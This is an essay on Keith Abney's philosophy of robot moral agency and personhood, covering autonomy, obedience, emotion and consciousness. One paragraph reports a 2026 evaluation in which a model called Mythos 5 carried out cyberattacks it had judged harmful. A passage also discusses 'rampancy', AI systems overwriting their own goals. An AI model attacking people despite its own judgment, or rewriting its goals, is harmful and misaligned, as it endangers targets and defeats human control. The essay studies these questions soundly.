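# Keith Abney on machine moral agency and robot personhood

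## Keith Abney's writings on robots and the concepts they use

Keith Abney is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. He has written on the ethics of robots since 2008, often with his colleague Patrick Lin. In some of that work, he considers whether a robot could be a moral agent, meaning a being that can judge right from wrong, act on that judgment and answer for what it does. He also considers the linked question of whether a robot could be a person, with the same moral standing as an adult human. The answers bear on who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, and on whether anyone could wrong a machine.

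Abney is a lecturer in the Philosophy Department at Cal Poly, according to the university's *Keith Abney* page, though the author biography on the OUP Canada page for one of his books lists him as a senior lecturer. He holds master's degrees in philosophy and in the history and philosophy of science from Notre Dame, and another in theology from Fuller Theological Seminary. His courses include ethics, logic, business ethics and the philosophy of biology. He is also a senior fellow of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, a Cal Poly think tank that Lin directs. Its members have worked since 2007 on the risks and ethics of new technologies, especially in security and defense.

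### The writings from 2008 to 2017

The earliest and longest of the relevant texts is *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research dated December 2008. Abney wrote it with Lin and George Bekey, who founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California. They asked what risks and ethical problems would follow if armed forces used robots that could decide on their own to fire on a target. The US Congress had already set deadlines for making a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems, which ran to 2032, did not contain the word "ethics". Most military robots of the time were semi-autonomous at best, so the report was largely about machines that did not yet exist.

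Following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the authors aimed for a robot that would behave better than human soldiers do, above all by committing fewer war crimes, and set aside the question of whether anybody could build a perfectly ethical one. A robot could presumably meet that standard without being a moral agent, since a machine can comply with a rule it does not understand. In their opening definitions, they also set aside free will, personhood and moral responsibility, saying that these would need a more exact notion of autonomy than their working one.

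But the authors return to personhood at the end of the section on law, in a part called "Crime, Punishment, and Personhood". The opening pages make it fairly clear why. One worry they list there is who would be responsible for unlawful or unintended harm, and their candidates range from the manufacturer to the field commander to "even the machine itself". If the machine is a candidate, they have to explain what kind of thing can be responsible.

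Abney then wrote several shorter pieces with Lin and Bekey. "Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World", which the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group dates to April 2011, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It examines which ethical and social problems robots raise as they spread from the military into the rest of life. The three returned to the ethics of robots in war in "Ethics, War, and Robots" (2013), listed on Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* page.

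Abney's main statement under his own name is the third chapter of *Robot Ethics*, "Robotics, Ethical Theory, and Metaethics: A Guide for the Perplexed". (Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.) He edited the book with Lin and Bekey for MIT Press. It came out in December 2011, though scholars usually cite it as 2012. The table of contents published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2011) lists Abney as the chapter's only author. The catalogue entry for the book gives the chapter's headings, starting with "Four Questions" and then "The Requirements of Moral Personhood: Robots and Their Implications". Going by the second heading, the chapter is about what a being must have to be a moral person, and what follows for robots. The book's reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* described the first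 three chapters together as a general introduction to robotics, ethics and the peculiarities of robot ethics.

Abney's second solo chapter, "Autonomous Robots and the Future of Just War Theory", appeared in 2013 in a handbook on ethics and war. Just war theory is the set of principles for when a state may go to war and how it may fight, and Abney asks what happens to those principles when robots do the fighting.

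Abney is also the sole author of a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), which he edited with Lin and the philosopher Ryan Jenkins for Oxford University Press. According to the contents on the OUP Canada page, it is chapter 23, "Robots and Space Ethics", and it is about what robots mean for the ethics of exploring and settling space. Other people wrote the chapters whose titles relate most directly to the standing of machines. Michael LaBossiere wrote on how to test the moral status of artificial beings, and James DiGiovanna wrote on artificial identity.

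### Talks and slides since 2018

Abney is not known to have written any argument from 2018 to 2026 on whether AI systems are persons or have rights. His public work in these years leaned toward space and war. His talks listed in the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Our invited talks and meetings* include one at an astrobiology conference in 2018, a panel on the future of war in 2020 and a talk on space ethics at a US Space Force base in 2023. He also took part in an American Bar Association institute on AI and robotics in January 2020. Two podcast interviews, dated January 2019 and April 2020 in the group's *Selected news and articles*, were about *Robot Ethics 2.0* and the place of advanced technology in everyday life.

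Abney comes closest in a set of lecture slides from April 2025, *AI/Robots and Ethics* (Abney, 2025). He listed what determines whether a risk is acceptable: whether the people exposed to it consent, how much they know, how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Under the heading of seriousness, he asked whether an AI risk must be acceptable to users, nonusers, the environment "or the AI itself". Asking whether a risk is acceptable *to* an AI treats the AI, at least for the purposes of the question, as something with interests, but Abney did not answer the question. He also asked two questions about agency, which he left open too: whether an AI can understand the ethical and social implications of its mistakes, and whether people should let a fully autonomous AI judge risks.

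In discussing human extinction on the slides, Abney gave a duty-based argument, the Extinction Principle, which forbids anyone to allow the extinction of "all creatures capable of moral obligation". The argument is that if there are absolute duties, there must be an absolute duty to keep in existence the beings who can obey them. Those beings are moral agents, and the wording does not require them to be human. If a robot could be a moral agent, then a future in which humanity died out and such robots lived on would not violate the principle as it stands. Abney did not spell out this consequence, and it is doubtful that he wants it, since the same slides treat the end of humanity as the thing to prevent. He also presented the principle as a deontological argument for a conclusion that consequentialists reach by different reasoning, and noted that virtue ethics may disagree with both. The principle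 is therefore weak evidence for his own view of machines, though it shows how quickly arguments about other subjects can raise the question of machine agency.

### How far the joint work shows Abney's own view

Most of the detailed argument on robot agency and legal standing is in the 2008 report, which has three authors. Lin and colleagues write as "we" throughout, all three signed the preface, and neither the title page nor the preface credits any part of the text to one of them. In the MIT Press volume three years later, Lin wrote the general introduction, Bekey wrote on trends in the technology, and Abney wrote on ethical theory. They may have divided the work on the report in a similar way, but Lin is also a philosopher, and the later division is too weak a basis for attributing any part of the report to Abney alone.

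Some of the ideas came from outside the team. In the preface, Lin and colleagues say they are indebted to Colin Allen, Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach for "counsel and contributions". They credit Wallach and Allen, who had just written a book on building morality into machines, for many of the discussions in the third section, on programming morality. They credit Asaro, who works on robots and the law, for his contribution to the fifth section, on law and responsibility. Those two sections contain most of the material on agency and personhood, so readers can't assume that the arguments in them began with Abney. An argument about the legal standing of robots, for example, might have come from Asaro, even though Lin and his two co-authors present it jointly.

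Abney was willing to put his name to the claim in 2008, in a text that he, Lin and Bekey called preliminary and whose key definitions they openly stipulated for convenience. His signature is some evidence that he held the view himself, but the evidence is much better if he also argues for it in a chapter of his own. Otherwise, the claim is a joint one by Lin, Bekey and Abney.

Editing a volume commits him to even less, as two chapters from the books he edited show. In the first book, the philosopher Steve Petersen holds that it is possible to create artificial people with the same full ethical standing as human beings. In the second, Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that ordinary moral duties do not apply to robots. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they reason that such duties apply only to moral agents. If robots are not phenomenally conscious, meaning that there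 is nothing it is like to be one, then there is good reason to think that they lack the mental capacities for agency. The three conclude that robots should be built to produce the best results, even if producing the best results is the wrong theory of ethics for human beings.

The two chapters do not flatly contradict each other, since one is about what people might someday create and the other depends on a condition about consciousness. But their outlooks are quite different, and an editor could hardly accept both in full. Jenkins co-wrote the second chapter and co-edited the book, so the chapter is evidence of Jenkins's views but not of Abney's, even though Abney's name is also on the cover.

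### Moral agents, moral patients, persons and legal persons

In robotics, an agent can be anything that acts in the world. Lin and colleagues count robots as agents in this minimal sense, and they define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. A Predator drone qualifies as a robot to the extent that it makes some decisions itself, such as how to navigate, but a remote-controlled toy car does not, because a person controls its every movement.

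A *moral* agent needs more than this. The three authors describe moral agency as the "ability to make moral judgments and choose one's actions accordingly", and they allow that some robots may have it. Their definition leaves out responsibility, which it is better to include because the dispute over military robots is largely about blame. A moral agent is then a being that can make moral judgments, act on them and bear responsibility for what it does. The drone that picks its own route makes choices, but they are not moral judgments, and if it crashes, investigators will look for a fault in the software or an error by the crew.

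A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, so they owe it concern for its own sake. An infant is the usual example of a patient that is not an agent, because hurting a baby wrongs it, but nobody holds a baby responsible for its actions. Being a patient and being an agent seem to require different capacities. Many philosophers think that the ability to feel pain is enough to make a being a patient, whereas an agent needs some grasp of reasons. A robot that reasoned about right and wrong but felt nothing might be an agent without being a patient. Whether such a machine could really be an agent is disputed.

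A *person* is a being with full moral standing, and need not be human. Petersen traces the distinction between "human", a biological category, and "person" to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, and cites the alien in the film *E.T.* as a person from another species. Not every moral patient is a person. Most people believe that torturing a dog is wrong, but also that a rescuer who can save either a dog or a child should save the child. On this view, the dog has moral standing, but not full moral standing.

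Sullins argues in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a moral agent need not be a person. He sets three requirements for a robot to be a moral agent. It must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. People must be able to explain its behavior only by ascribing to it a disposition or intention to do good or harm. It must also behave in a way that shows an understanding of responsibility. All three requirements concern how the robot operates and how observers make sense of it.

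The infant raises the same problem. If a baby has full moral standing, then it is a person but not an agent. Some philosophers reject this because they make rational agency a condition of being a person, and they then have to explain why killing a baby is as grave as almost everyone thinks it is. The difference between the two usages matters when reading Abney, because a list of "requirements of moral personhood" will look quite different depending on whether it sets out what a being needs to have duties or what it needs for others to owe it full concern.

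A *legal person* is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. An infant is a legal person, and can inherit a house long before becoming a moral agent. So is a corporation, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court, but is arguably not a moral patient. Shareholders who vote to dissolve a company may wrong its employees or creditors, but it is hard to see how they also wrong the company itself. Moral persons can also lack legal personality. For centuries the law in many countries treated enslaved people as property, which did not lessen their moral standing. A legislature could therefore give robots the legal status of a company without supposing that they can be wronged, and refusing them that status would not prove that they cannot be.

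## Autonomy, obedience and moral agency

Lin and colleagues allow that robots could be moral agents, able to make moral judgments and act on them. Later in the document, they argue that a military robot could not be to blame for anything it did. Whether both claims can be true depends largely on what they mean by autonomy.

### What makes a machine autonomous

The authors define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, and each part of the definition excludes something. "Powered" excludes a small sensor that drifts on the wind and drops a payload when a thermal switch trips. "Acts" excludes a desktop computer, which exerts almost no force on its surroundings, and "thinks" excludes a coffee machine. By thinking, they mean making some decisions without an outside controller, so that the machine at least appears to deliberate, but they do not require it to make meaningful choices.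 Every robot therefore has some autonomy, and they admit in a footnote that "autonomous robot" is strictly redundant.

They start from Bekey's earlier definition of autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without any external control. They then raise an objection. A robot is a mobile computer running a program that people wrote, so those people seem to control it from outside, in which case no robot is autonomous.

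They begin their reply with an avatar, a virtual-world character that a program runs without further human input. Most people would call the avatar at least semi-autonomous. Yet a human is still among the causes of whatever it does, even if another program wrote the program, because somebody wrote that one. If autonomy required a causal chain with no people in it, no artifact could be autonomous. They see a parallel with a familiar argument against free will, which holds that in a deterministic world our behavior has outside causes for which we are not responsible, so we are not responsible for the behavior either.

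They stipulate, without trying to refute that argument, that artificial autonomy is possible and that a machine can have it even if its design determines in advance what it will do in given conditions. To allow this, they leave programmers and designers out of the causal chain and count control as external only if it occurs after the machine is switched on. The final definition therefore includes the phrase "once the machine is activated".

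This is a reasonable working definition. An officer who briefs a patrol and sends it out does not control it the way a child with a joystick controls a toy car. But stipulating a definition can't show that a robot is responsible for anything, and the authors don't claim it does.

Lin and colleagues also consider a rival account by Patrick Hew, of Australia's defense science organization, who measured autonomy by how long a system runs before it checks back with a human. By this measure, a fully remote-controlled machine has no autonomy because it checks back constantly, while an armed landmine has infinite autonomy because it never does. Lin and colleagues reject this measure for ethical purposes because the risks that concern them come from a system's ability to make choices nobody foresaw. They also think it is incoherent to call an unthinking object, such as a landmine or a toaster, autonomous.

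A landmine seems to fit their definition too, since it can operate in the real world for years without external control. They could exclude it because it does not think, but they explain thinking partly in terms of autonomy, so each definition depends partly on the other. A robot differs from a mine because it makes decisions, but they say little about what a decision is.

The scale of autonomy that they sketch in a footnote has a similar problem. It runs from bacteria and other simple organisms, which are unthinking automatons, through semi-autonomous beings such as children, some animals and some robots of 2008, to fully autonomous moral agents. The scale seems to measure something closer to judgment. It can't be measuring freedom from external control, because children rank above bacteria even though adults supervise children and nobody supervises bacteria. The scale also suggests that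 a robot could become a moral agent by acquiring more of what robots already have, which they deny in their later argument about obedience.

### Operational and functional morality

Some robots work in settings so narrow that their designers can foresee every option and program the right response to each. The authors call these robots *operationally* moral. They don't have to evaluate consequences, work out which rule applies or rank conflicting rules, and the people who design and deploy them entirely control their conduct.

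Lin and colleagues think that this will not be enough for many robots, because machines are gaining autonomy and people will use them in settings and ways that their designers did not anticipate. Engineers also cannot predict how very complex systems will behave given new inputs. Such robots will need *functional* morality, the capacity to assess moral considerations and respond to them.

The authors describe a case in which a commander orders a robot to attack a house that shelters insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls, and it detects many children inside. It refuses because it has been instructed to minimize civilian casualties. The authors ask whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have the better view of the situation, or to the commander, and they leave the question open.

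An engineer could get the same refusal from an operationally moral robot by adding a rule against firing whenever a child is in range. But the laws of war require force to be proportionate to the military goal, and nobody has put precise numbers on what is proportionate. One unsettled question is whether it is permissible to kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will die as well. A robot that had to decide this for itself would be weighing moral considerations, or at least doing something that looked a lot like it.

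A functionally moral robot therefore appears to meet the authors' definition of moral agency, which doesn't mention where the robot's values came from. Whether it would also need emotions or consciousness is a separate dispute. The robot might still fall short of moral agency in the fuller sense, which includes responsibility for one's actions.

Although the application is not Abney's, a recent case suggests that a machine can have one of the two abilities in the definition without the other. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often judged a cyberattack harmful when they asked about it separately, yet information that the target was a real person did not lower its attack rate. This gap does not prove that the model lacks the ability to act on its judgments,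 since people also act against their better judgment without ceasing to be moral agents, but it does suggest that correct answers about right and wrong are poor evidence of that ability.

### The obedience argument

Lin and colleagues expect armed forces to build robots that follow commands slavishly, and they call this design a "slave morality". The phrase has nothing to do with Nietzsche's use of it. It might suggest that the robot is a victim, but that would depend on whether it is a moral patient, and the argument here is about agency. It runs roughly as follows:

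1. A military robot can choose the means to its goals but not the goals themselves, and it always has the goal of obeying its commander.
2. Kantian autonomy, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, is the capacity to choose one's own goals and principles, so the robot lacks it.
3. On a duty-based (deontological) ethics, only a being with Kantian autonomy can have moral duties or violate them.
4. On that ethics, then, all moral questions about the robot are really questions about its commander.

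The authors do not state the third step here. They come close in their section on risk, where they deny that a robot without Kantian autonomy can be responsible under deontological, natural law or virtue theories.

If the argument works, a duty-based view leaves no robot ethics, only the ethics of people who command robots. Lin and colleagues treat this as an apparently conclusive reason to give up duty-based ethics for military robots. In their view, robot ethics is crucially about the consequences of using robots, while a strict deontologist must follow the rules whatever the consequences.

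They also object on more practical grounds that rules conflict, and that perhaps no finite set of rules could guarantee good behavior in every situation. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being, but a robot following it would have to know that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier was not an attacker. The law would also stop a military robot from fighting.

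The practical complaints are stronger than the supposedly conclusive one. Even if every moral question about the robot is really a question about its commander, one of those questions is whether the commander should have sent it out, given what it might do. Taking care not to kill bystanders is a duty, and nobody can fulfill it without thinking about consequences. Robot ethics would then be part of the ethics of command, just as the ethics of landmines is about the people who make and lay them. And even if the robot has no duties of its own, that is no reason not to program it with rules.

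### A limited virtuous character

Abney and his co-authors prefer a robot with a good character, an idea they take from virtue ethics. A virtue ethicist asks what an action reveals about the person who does it, rather than which rule applies. Following Aristotle, the authors hold that people acquire virtues through experience and good habits.

They proposed that engineers program some of the robot's standards from the top down and let it learn the rest from the bottom up, through trial, error and feedback. A robot that relied only on programmed rules could do horrible things in a situation its programmers had not imagined, while one that relied only on learning would have no guidance in situations beyond its experience. Neural networks were a promising way to learn virtues, since theorists had already compared their training to Aristotle's account of habit. But a learned pattern did not explain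 why the machine acted as it did. The programmed virtues could help explain its actions and serve as a check on what the network had learned.

What counts as a virtue depends partly on one's role, which suits an army. The authors' example is good eyesight, which is a virtue in a rifleman because it helps with the job. They reject programming a military robot for general altruism because it has to kill some people. It should instead be fierce toward enemies, helpful to allies and able to tell them apart reliably, even in unforeseen situations.

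A fully virtuous robot was well beyond the engineering of 2008, so Lin and colleagues settle for a robot with a "virtuous partial character", sent only into situations that such a character can handle. Engineers would program in the laws of war and the rules of engagement for each mission, and the robot would obey them steadfastly as a proxy for a full morality. Because this is mostly rule-following, the virtuous robot would, in the near term, be hard to tell from the rule-bound robot that Lin and colleagues have just rejected.

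Abney and his co-authors are also inconsistent. They reject deontology because it is incompatible with a slave morality, but their section on risk says that a robot with a slave morality is not responsible under virtue ethics either. The most likely reason they still prefer virtue ethics is that they understand virtue as excellence in a role. They describe moral standards as hypothetical imperatives, which link good means to good ends. A robot that chooses only the means can follow such standards as long as somebody else supplies good ends. Aristotle, however, thought that a virtuous person chooses good actions for their own sake. By that standard, an obedient robot's virtue is closer to a useful ability, such as a rifleman's eyesight, than to a moral virtue, such as his courage.

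### The soldier under orders

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that deploying autonomous military robots is wrong because nobody, including the robots, could be responsible for their war crimes. Lin and colleagues use the slave morality to reply that an obedient robot is a tool, so responsibility normally falls on the officer who chose to use it.

They anticipate the objection that Nazi war criminals also claimed to be following orders. They answer that a human soldier, or even a human slave, can disobey, however harsh the punishment, while a properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake. They argue that nobody can morally blame a being that is not free to disobey.

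That principle is plausible. If someone drugged a soldier so that he could not refuse an order, most people would blame whoever drugged him. The soldier is excused because he could not refuse, not because he was given an order.

The principle applies less clearly to the robots the authors recommend. In discussing the laws of war, they count it as an advantage that a properly programmed robot would refuse immoral orders, whereas armies train human soldiers to follow all orders. The robot outside the house full of children does refuse, which undermines the premise that it always obeys its commander. It can disobey the commander, at least when an order conflicts with the laws of war, but it can't disobey its program, which ranks those laws above the order. When the robot refuses, it is hard to see why the moral question should be about the commander and not about whoever wrote or approved the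 program.

The authors already accept that a robot can act on its own even if its design determined the action. They would therefore need a further argument to claim that this is not really disobedience, or that the robot could not have refused, because its program determined what it did.

The human soldier is not obviously different here. Many philosophers think a soldier could have refused an order, in the sense that matters for blame, if he would have refused had he recognized that it was wrong. He could meet this condition even if prior causes determined everything he did. The robot may meet a similar condition, since it would have refused if it had detected the children. Lin and colleagues explicitly set aside the view, held by philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, that humans are merely complex robots. They therefore need another difference between the soldier and the machine, and they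 rely on the soldier's ability to choose his own goals.

### Two senses of autonomy

The authors use "autonomy" in two senses, and they are mostly open about it. A robot that runs without external control is autonomous in the sense that it regulates itself, but it lacks Kantian autonomy if it cannot choose its goals. It is consistent to say that a robot has machine autonomy but is not responsible for what it does.

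They do not always keep the two senses of autonomy apart, though. In replying to Sparrow, they write that autonomy requires at least the capacity to give or withhold consent. Their working definition of machine autonomy has no such requirement, and the robots that satisfy it presumably cannot consent to anything. The scale from bacteria to moral agents also conflates the two senses, since it treats moral agency as the far end of the autonomy that robots already have.

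A harder problem is whether the distinction between means and goals will hold once a robot can learn. The authors think it will. One part of the program would revise itself as the robot discovered better means, while another part, containing the laws of war and the rules of engagement, would stay fixed. They call the possibility that an AI might overwrite its own goals "rampancy". A rampant robot might acquire Kantian autonomy, and responsibility would then move from the commander to the robot. They want to avoid this under any circumstances, partly because of the danger to humans.

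But a robot could shape its goals without overwriting any of them. The goal of using proportionate force leaves open how many civilian deaths would be too many for a given target. If the robot learns an answer from experience, it has helped to define the goal, not just found a better way to achieve it.

Humans, like robots, do not choose all their goals themselves. Lin and colleagues write that evolution has hard-wired people with rules that leave much of their behavior open, and that indoctrination, peers and other learning then shape their character. They also imagine a reply to Sparrow in which a child raised from infancy by military parents to be a soldier can still choose another path as an adult. If this partial control over one's goals is enough for Kantian autonomy, a robot that learns to interpret its goals may have a little of it. A stricter standard that required choosing all one's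 goals from scratch would exclude human soldiers too.

The best reply is probably that the soldier can reject the whole scheme and desert, whereas the robot can never reject the laws of war. This difference is real, but it may not be the one that matters for moral agency. Someone too decent ever to shoot a child is no less a moral agent. Kant also denied that people could pick their moral principles at will, since he held that reason gives everyone the same moral law. The decent person seems to differ from the robot in understanding why shooting the child would be wrong, and a robot with fixed goals could either have or lack that understanding.

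## What a robot would need to be a person

In his 2012 chapter, Abney imagines creatures that can deliberate about what to do but lack emotions, and asks whether robots like that could be moral persons. He answers, "Yes, they could". In *Why Can't We Regard Robots As People?*, Schmiljun (2018) quotes the central passage of this argument and disputes it.

### The argument from deliberation

In Schmiljun's paraphrase, a being with a deliberative system can represent alternative futures in its mind and choose its actions by which of those futures it wishes to experience. A soldier deliberates when he pictures what will happen if he fires and what will happen if he waits, and then decides to wait. Abney contrasts deliberation with an "ancestral emotional system", presumably meaning older responses, such as fear, that humans share with other animals. The argument seems to go as follows:

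1. A being that can deliberate, and act on its deliberations, has what moral personhood requires.
2. Psychopaths and sociopaths have missing or defective emotional responses, yet they remain persons and are morally and legally responsible for their crimes.
3. Moral personhood therefore does not require emotions.
4. A robot could deliberate without having emotions.
5. A robot without emotions could therefore be a moral person.

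Schmiljun reports only that Abney thinks deliberation is *necessary* for being a person, which is too weak to support the conclusion. Citizenship, for example, is necessary for voting in most national elections, but a six-year-old citizen can't vote. Abney needs deliberation to be sufficient, or at least needs a robot without emotions to be able to meet every other requirement.

Schmiljun credits the phrase "deliberative system capable of agency" to both Abney and Gianmarco Veruggio, the Italian roboticist who co-wrote the book's epilogue with Abney. But Schmiljun cites page 47, and the epilogue runs from page 347 to page 364, according to the reference list in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021). The phrase almost certainly comes from Abney's own chapter, which would make this part of the argument his alone.

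In the epilogue, he and Veruggio require self-consciousness as well as deliberation. They argue that a robot would not have to be biologically human to be a moral person if it had "first-person self-consciousness and deliberative agency". They call these two capacities the hallmark of moral personhood and say that moral responsibility usually requires them. In their view, only a robot that reasoned self-consciously about ethics and freely chose what to do would be a full moral agent, responsible in place of its makers. A robot that followed its programmers' moral code without being aware of it would not qualify, and neither would the obedient military robot of the 2008 report. Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, lists the epilogue among many works that put human-like self-awareness in machines a long way off.

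To support the claim that biology is not crucial, Veruggio and Abney imagine gradually replacing all of someone's higher brain functions with robotic parts, without interrupting their self-consciousness. They ask why the result would not be a moral person, given that people with artificial arms and legs are full moral persons.

This is a good argument against the view that a person has to be made of flesh. It is weaker support for the claim that a robot could be a person, because it assumes that self-consciousness survives the operation, which is what a skeptic doubts. The skeptic could say that the patient's awareness would fade during the operation, perhaps with no change in behavior. The patient also starts with a lifetime of human experience, which a newly built robot lacks.

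Schmiljun reads Abney, Veruggio and Petersen as believing that personhood emerges once the right components are in place, although he concedes that none of them says so explicitly. His objection is different: if nobody can deduce an emergent property from knowledge of the parts, engineers can't be sure that they have the right parts. That may be true, but engineers could still make a person without knowing this, just as parents have always produced persons without being able to explain how matter gives rise to a mind.

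### The psychopath example

Abney's argument depends on psychopaths lacking emotion and being fully responsible, and both claims are open to dispute. Psychopaths generally feel anger, boredom and excitement, but mainly lack empathy and guilt. The example may therefore show that someone can be responsible without those two feelings, but it is weak evidence about a being with no emotions at all. Such a being might not care which future came about, and would then have no reason to deliberate. A robot could rank outcomes without feeling anything about them, but much of the dispute is about whether a ranking amounts to a wish.

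Courts do convict psychopaths, but partly to protect the public. Some philosophers think psychopaths are less than fully blameworthy because they can't see a moral wrong as anything more than a broken rule. And even if psychopaths are plainly persons, that could be because they are conscious and can feel pain. A robot might lack those capacities as well as the emotions.

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey takes the opposite view to Abney's. As Danaher (2019) reconstructs her argument in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, moral agency depends on emotions, especially those that people direct at one another, such as empathy, shame and resentment. Emotions depend on biology, so a robot cannot be a moral agent. Danaher thinks the biology is somewhat beside the point, since the real claim is about emotions.

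That claim has some merit, because blaming someone is partly a demand that they feel sorry, and it seems pointless to demand this of a machine that can't. But people still blame psychopaths after learning that they feel no remorse, and many become angrier. Sharkey could reply that these people are mistaken and that the psychopath is merely dangerous. The disagreement would then be mostly about psychopaths rather than robots.

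A weaker emotional requirement might be easier to defend. DeBaets (2014) argues that a machine needs physical embodiment, adaptive learning, "empathy in action" and an orientation toward the good to become a moral agent, and that people will probably be able to build such a machine. If empathy in action means noticing what others need and responding to it, a robot could perhaps have it without feeling anything. But these look more like the requirements for a *good* moral agent. A con man who works out what his victims need and uses it to rob them is clearly responsible for what he does, though he shows neither empathy nor an orientation toward the good.

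*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) is closer to Abney's view. It argues that agency requires reasons for acting, and that a robot can have them without showing emotions or other human traits. The robot also need not reason about every movement. People who brush their teeth out of habit are still agents as long as they choose when to pick up the toothbrush. This seems right about agency in general, but it leaves open whether a being without feelings could grasp *moral* reasons, and Sharkey would challenge the paper on this point.

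### Whether the 2008 report conflicts with the chapter

Lin and colleagues were more cautious about emotion in 2008. They wrote that a robot's capacity to appreciate and respond to moral challenges may depend on semantic understanding, consciousness, a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others want and intend) and "perhaps even the capacity to feel pain or empathy". They saw building a moral machine as a problem of moral psychology rather than moral calculation.

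The two texts do not strictly conflict. The 2008 list is about what a robot might need to function well among people, and the text treats emotions and social skills largely as sources of information. For example, a nurse who sees a patient wince learns something that isn't on the chart. Abney's later claim is about what could be a moral person, and some persons are very bad at morality. The 2008 text also allows that a machine might have something functionally similar to emotions instead of real emotions.

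Some tension remains. If a robot could not even appreciate a moral challenge without empathy, then blaming it for a wrong choice would be as unfair as blaming a deaf sentry for not hearing a shout. Lin and colleagues also count empathy among the few virtues that apply in every social role. They remark that lacking a conscience might be a virtue in a hitman as a hitman, but not as a person. On that view, a robot without empathy would be a defective person, though perhaps still a person.

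The report is hedged, and not all the ideas in that part of it were Abney's, so it would be rash to conclude that he changed his mind.

### Infants and chess programs

Schmiljun's main objection to Abney is that some human beings can't deliberate. A baby can't, and an adult may lose the ability in an accident. If persons must be able to deliberate, then neither the baby nor the injured adult is a person.

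Abney can answer the objection if by "moral person" he means a being with moral duties. Babies have no such duties, but that does not imply that anyone may harm them. If he means a being with full moral standing, however, the objection is serious.

Even then, the objection about babies counts only against the claim that deliberation is necessary for personhood, whereas Abney's conclusion about robots depends on deliberation being sufficient. He could say that a deliberating robot would be a person and that a baby is a person for some other reason. The word "hallmark" in the epilogue fits this reading fairly well, because a hallmark on a spoon shows that it is silver, but a silver spoon may not have one.

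The philosopher Robert Spaemann, whom Schmiljun also discusses, counts every human being as a person from the start, including infants. He allows that all members of another natural species, possibly dolphins, would be persons if the species had an inner life and its adults were often rational and self-conscious. This view includes the baby and the accident victim, but it excludes artificial beings by definition, however closely they resemble people, which is partly why Schmiljun rejects it.

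Treating deliberation as sufficient for personhood is also a problem, because a chess program represents thousands of possible futures and compares them to choose a move, and nobody thinks it is a person. Abney presumably means more than this by deliberation, since his deliberator has wishes.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes three levels of agency. *Intentional* agency is the capacity to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. *Reflective* agency adds the ability to endorse those states on reflection, and *rational* agency adds the ability to assess them. Abney's deliberator has at least intentional agency, but responsibility plausibly requires more. For example, it would be hard to blame a guard who could never consider whether his desire to shoot was a good one.

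Language models are a harder case than chess programs because they can list several courses of action, give reasons for and against each, and revise their answer when someone criticizes it. This behavior looks much like rational agency. But a written assessment of a desire is not evidence that there was a desire to assess, so the question of whether the machine wants anything remains.

### Consciousness

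Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, in the second volume that Abney co-edited, infer that robots probably can't be moral agents if they have no conscious experience. This may be compatible with Abney's view, because he describes his robot only as lacking emotions. In the epilogue, Abney and Veruggio require first-person self-consciousness, and the brain-replacement case makes little sense unless the patient goes on having experiences. If they mean that self-consciousness involves experience, they agree with Talbot, Jenkins and Purves on the requirement, and the remaining question is whether a robot could ever meet it. If they mean only that the robot keeps an accurate model of itself, a machine with no experience could qualify, and the two views conflict.

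Kenneth Himma argues that deliberation itself requires consciousness. If he is right, a robot without conscious experience fails Abney's test whether or not emotion is also required, and so does the chess program.

Semler (2025) disputes the consciousness requirement, arguing that moral agency is possible without it. Semler discusses one version of the requirement, the "searchlight view", which holds that people are responsible only for what they are consciously aware of, because awareness gives them the relevant knowledge. George Sher, who named the view, rejected it. A father who forgets that his baby is in the back of a hot car is not conscious of the danger, but many people would still hold him responsible.

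That kind of case shows that someone can be responsible for an act without being conscious of what matters about it, but not that a being could be responsible without ever being conscious of anything. The philosopher Maureen Sie denies that each moral action needs deliberate awareness, but still thinks that a moral agent must be conscious.

Anyone who holds that a moral agent must have experiences has to explain what experience contributes. The usual suggestion is that nobody can fully understand why pain is bad without having felt some. But people born unable to feel physical pain know that they shouldn't burn others, and presumably understand why. This suggests that a moral agent can understand a harm without having experienced that particular harm. It doesn't show that a robot with no experiences could do the same, because these people have felt fear and disappointment. It is reasonable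 to doubt that such a robot could be a moral agent, but the case against it is not conclusive.

Sullins avoids the problem by looking at behavior. None of his three conditions for robot agency mentions consciousness, and they are easier to check than whether a machine has wishes. But one condition is that observers can explain what the robot does only by ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and whether a robot meets it depends on who is explaining. A patient may be unable to make sense of a care robot without supposing that it means well, while the engineer who built it can trace the same behavior to its training. If the engineer's explanation counts, the robot was never an agent, but if the patient's does, the robot could stop being an agent once the patient learns how it works. Abney's account avoids this difficulty because whether a robot deliberates does not depend on who is watching.

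### Whether anyone could wrong a robot

Even if Abney is right that a robot without emotions could be a moral agent, it might not be a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. Abney did not defend rights for robots in the passages on deliberation. The nearest thing to a position is in the preface to the 2012 volume, which Lin (2011) reproduced in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*. The preface lists the possibility that people should give robots rights or moral consideration among the "more distant (but nonetheless plausible)" concerns. As an editor, Abney evidently thought the question worth a section of the book.

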